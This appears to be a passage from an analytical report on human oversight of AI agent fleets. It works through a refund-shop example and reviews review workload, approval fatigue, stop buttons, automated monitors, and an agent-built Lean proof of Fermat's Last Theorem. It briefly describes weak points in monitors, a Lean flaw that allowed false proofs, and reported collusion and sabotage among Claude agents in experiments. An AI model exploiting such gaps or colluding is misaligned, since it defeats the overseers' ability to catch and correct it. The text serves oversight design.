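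Better-placed sources describe much the same role in different terms. Security Management uses "Human-on-the-Loop" for people who audit an agent's rules and the limits of its authority. An article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that at high levels of autonomy, system design and governance must secure human engagement, and that human judgement should define "command authority". The article is about military operations and does not draw on the European phrase.

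The fleet version keeps much of the 2019 definition. It covers how a system is used, its limits and the power to stop it, and it does not require a person to look at every case. It is also firmer in one respect, because its description includes thresholds and a kill switch, whereas the expert group wrote only that command "can include" discretion and overrides. But the expert group also wanted people to oversee the wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. In the MEXC text, the purpose is to keep agents as extensions of human strategy, which in a company means the company's strategy.

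The refund shop would meet this version with its cap, its thresholds and a manager who can shut the fleet down. To meet the 2019 definition, someone would also need to be able to examine what happens to customers whose claims the agents refuse, and to decide that a person should handle certain claims. The 2017 opinion would also give a say to the employees who used to handle refunds and now get only the cases the agents pass on, whereas a command centre can run the fleet without consulting them.

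## 2025 to 2026: watching and overriding many agents at once

A manager can set one spending cap for forty agents, but she can override a refund only if somebody has noticed it, so overriding takes more staff time as the agents do more. Suppose the online shop's forty refund agents together take 1,200 actions an hour, or one every three seconds. Some actions pay a refund, while others refuse a claim or ask the customer for a photograph.

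A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each action gets through 240 an hour, a fifth of the total. Five people working without breaks could review everything, but paying them would use up much of the money the shop hoped to save. Their reviews would also be shallow, because someone who reads 240 words a minute can read only about 60 words in 15 seconds. That might cover the customer's complaint, but not the delivery record and the agent's reasons as well.

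The usual alternative is to let software pick out the cases that need a person. If it flags 2 per cent of 1,200 actions an hour, the reviewer gets 24 cases and can spend two and a half minutes on each. That is enough for proper attention to those cases, but it leaves no time for the other 1,176 actions. Flags also arrive unevenly, so a queue forms whenever several come at once. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, 36 cases arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 12. After an eight-hour shift, 96 cases are waiting, which is another four hours' work. The rate is most likely to rise, and the reviewer to fall behind, when something has gone wrong.

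### Reading what an agent did

These calculations assume that a person who reviews a case can tell whether the agent handled it properly. Passi and Singh give reasons to doubt this in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their output and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

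In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists thought the agent had succeeded until they examined how it had reached the answer. A refund agent could likewise pay the right sum for a bad reason, such as a customer's insistence. A reviewer who checked only the payment would approve it and miss the risk that the agent might also pay insistent customers who had no valid claim.

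Checking how agents reached an answer takes much longer than checking the answer itself. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs four specialist agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable, because the explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

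Passi and Singh distinguish between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing its work afterwards. They consider monitoring exceptionally difficult because the overseer has to interpret the same mass of information as an auditor while the agent is still acting. Steering, which largely corresponds to setting limits, also has drawbacks. In a small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it use more computing and so made it more expensive to run. Someone also has to write the detailed instructions, which offsets some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

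The laboratory did have some quick checks. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. The shop could make a similar check by comparing its refunds for lost parcels with the number of parcels the courier reports lost. If customers were sharing a story that the agents always believed, refunds would climb while reported losses stayed flat, and a manager could quickly see this without reading any cases.

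Such a check can also miss errors. The researcher gave the example of an agent moving data between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. Every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Similarly, the number of refunds the shop issues could match the number of lost parcels even if the refunds go to the wrong customers.

The primer's evidence is a handful of detailed cases, so it doesn't show how often agents fail or how often people miss the failures. But the people in those cases were specialists whose job was to find agents' mistakes. If they initially accepted a faulty analysis, a clerk with 15 seconds per case will probably do no better.

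### When approval becomes a habit

Reviewers also pay less attention with practice. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying close attention to the requests. Their position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Passi is an author of both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

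One study they cite, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, found that experienced software developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. The developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts are sensible when time is short, but they fail when oversight matters, such as when an agent departs from its plan. Similarly, a refund reviewer might learn to trust every claim that comes with a photograph.

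More reliable agents make this worse. If one action in 10,000 were wrong, a reviewer checking 240 an hour would encounter an error about every 42 hours, or roughly once a working week. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find. The shop might still be right to choose the more reliable agents, since customers would suffer fewer mistakes, but it could no longer count on the reviewer to catch the ones that remained.

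Mitchell and colleagues also argue that oversight weakens the overseer's skills. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. At the shop, employees who used to settle every kind of claim now see only the unusual ones. They gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which they need to recognise a strange one. Billings had made a similar point about pilots. New employees at the shop may never acquire that sense. Some of the evidence for this loss of skill comes from people using AI for other purposes, such as writing essays, so it suggests but does not prove that people who supervise agents are affected in the same way.

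Knowledge of the work seems to matter. Anthropic studied sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that success depended on how well people understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. This suggests the shop would do better to have a former refund clerk oversee its agents than an engineer who has never dealt with a customer. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and succeeding at a task is different from catching an agent's mistakes.

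Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents, and deployers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. The shop could have each reviewer settle ten ordinary claims a day without seeing the agent's answer. At two and a half minutes each, these would take 25 minutes. A reviewer with 24 flagged cases an hour has no time for this, so the shop would have to employ more people or flag fewer cases.

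### Stopping, overriding and undoing

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agents have been refusing valid claims from customers whose parcels went to a neighbour. She can stop all the agents, which prevents more refusals but makes everyone else wait. She can override one refusal, which helps that customer, but the agents will go on refusing others. To undo the effects, she would have to find everyone the agents had refused for this reason, pay them, and try to reach those who had given up. The table compares this error with the opposite one.

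| Response | Valid claim refused | Refund paid to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the fleet | Prevents more refusals, but this customer still has no money | Prevents more payments, but this money has gone |
| Overriding the decision | Pays this customer, but the agents may refuse the next one | Works only if the payment has not yet left |
| Undoing the effects | Means finding and paying everyone affected | Means asking for the money back, perhaps in vain |

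A company can be good at one of these and bad at the others. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that an overseer of a high-risk system be able to reverse its output, but if a refusal is changed to an approval three weeks later, the person affected has still gone that long without the money. Stopping can also create new errors. If the fleet halts after an agent has paid a refund but before it has marked the order as refunded, another agent may pay the customer again when work resumes. To stop the fleet safely, the shop needs a record that ties each payment to its order.

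Companies tend to advertise the user's power to stop an agent. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before taking important actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button helps only people who can tell what the agent has done and when they need to pause it. They say timely intervention depends on knowing what a system can and cannot do, seeing enough of its work, and having real control over it. They found that builders concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

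Suppose the shop's night clerk sees refunds running at twice the usual rate. The cause may be fraud or a fire in a courier's van, and the two look the same on her screen. If it was the van and she stops the agents for an hour, hundreds of honest customers wait and her manager asks why. If she spends ten minutes finding out first, the agents take another 200 actions. The courier's figures for lost parcels would help her choose in a way that even a perfectly reliable stop button does not.

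The clerk also needs permission to stop the agents. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo its work, and that they give these people time and training. The shop should also decide in advance how it will treat a clerk who stops the agents over a false alarm, because a clerk who is blamed will wait longer next time.

### The cost of delay

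Even an immediate decision takes time to carry out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. That is a very different setting, but if the refund fleet took as long to stop, it would carry out about 12 more actions, which at €200 each could cost at most €2,400. Payments already on their way to the bank would need a separate block.

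The shop could easily tolerate that, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a case from September in which OpenAI's monitors flagged a research agent within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work two and a half hours after that. A faster stop button would have made almost no difference to that delay, in which the refund fleet would take 3,000 actions.

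OpenAI has also tried to shorten the time people take to decide. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The work therefore stops if nobody responds, whereas with an ordinary stop button it continues until a supervisor acts. The refund shop could not sensibly apply this rule to each of its 24 flagged cases an hour, because one overdue case would stop the whole fleet. It could apply the rule to a few fleet-wide alarms, such as refunds far above the courier's reported losses. Thirty minutes would still allow 600 actions, so the shop might choose five minutes, which allows 100.

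The stop system also has to handle breakdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the halts, which is designed to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models' output if it fails itself. A shop whose monitoring screen went blank at night could likewise pause its agents until the screen was working again.

Limits set in advance are still necessary. With a cap of €20,000 an hour, a clerk who takes an hour to understand an alarm can lose at most €20,000. The cap does not cover wrongful refusals, so protection against those depends much more on how quickly someone notices them.

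### One researcher and dozens of agents

A large mathematics project succeeded with very little human review. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how a researcher at Anthropic and dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Reading them all at one line a second, day and night, would take a person five months.

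People made few decisions during the run. Martin refers to "direction from a researcher", but Anthropic's technical report describes a small team that started the project, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. The team wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem, and nobody assigned tasks to individual agents.

The humans' most important decisions may have been about how the agents worked together. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving them to a platform called Prove2Me solved this problem. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, presents Prove2Me as its members' work. The platform links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see which ones are ready to prove. An overseer who had read the agents'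 output line by line would probably have missed the earlier problem, because it lay in how the project was organised.

Lean checked the proofs, while the agents checked one another's intermediate statements. The agents could misjudge a statement, but such a mistake could only waste time, because Lean would accept the final theorem only if the whole chain of reasoning held. People therefore had to check that the one line stating the theorem matched what they meant, and could leave the other 13 million lines to Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic quotes, confirmed that the result assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

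In a later Anthropic experiment, 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the researcher's direction. According to Martin, people had chosen the tools, the 60 statements to prove and the division into leader and helpers, and had cut the agents off from the internet. While the agents worked, software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action. The leader received 19 automatic reminders of the time left. The experiment suggests that people can do nearly all their directing beforehand if a machine can reliably judge the result. It does not show that the first researcher was unnecessary, because the agents started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

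The refund shop has no such judge. A program can confirm that a payment went to the card the customer used, or that the fleet stayed below its cap, but it cannot prove that a parcel never arrived, and nobody has a short definition of a fair refusal. The mathematical case therefore supports human command over fleets most strongly where people can say exactly what they want and test whether they got it.

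### Trusting the checkers

Defenders of automated oversight can reply that the shop does not need proof of every decision. Random samples would reveal widespread faults, alerts would flag suspicious cases, and simple programs would check payments. People would then command the agents as a factory manager commands a production line, without inspecting every item.

Checking a random sample of the fleet's actions takes little time. If a fault affects 5 per cent of actions, a sample of 60 will include at least one faulty action about 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each action will finish in a quarter of an hour, but still has to recognise the fault. Sampling is of little use to an individual customer. If the agents wrongly refuse one person among 1,200, a sample of 60 has only a 5 per cent chance of including her case, so she needs a simple way to reach a person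 who can reconsider it.

The objection is that alerts and automated checks only move trust from the agents to other machines. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response, including a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it. People can overrule the software on the cases it passes to them, but they never see the ones it dismisses.

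Even a very strict checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that made two of its ways of evaluating the same text give different results. A user could exploit that contradiction to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed part of the flaw within about three hours and the rest within five days. The flaw does not cast doubt on Anthropic's proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms, but it means that people who rely on a checking program need someone to look for errors in the program itself.

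Relying on machines does not by itself mean losing command, since a pilot who trusts an altimeter is still in command. It matters more whether people can test a checking system without relying on the system it checks. If the shop's alert software runs on the same model as its agents, a false story that gets past the agents may well get past the software too. The courier's list of lost parcels avoids this problem because a customer's story can't change it. The shop can also submit invented fraudulent claims and count how many the software flags. This measures how well the software catches tricks that someone has already thought of, while random samples give some chance of finding others.

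With independent checks like these, a manager can be said to oversee the fleet's activity, though she does not control each decision. But the 2019 definition also covers a system's wider effects, which may not appear in any single case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results. Each refund agent might be slightly too ready to ask for another photograph. No alert would flag this, because the request is reasonable in any one case, but across 1,200 actions an hour it could lead many customers to give up, especially those who find the website hard to use.

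The shop would discover this only if it counted abandoned claims and checked who had abandoned them. Complaints to a consumer organisation or a regulator might reveal the problem, but neither body could press the shop's stop button.
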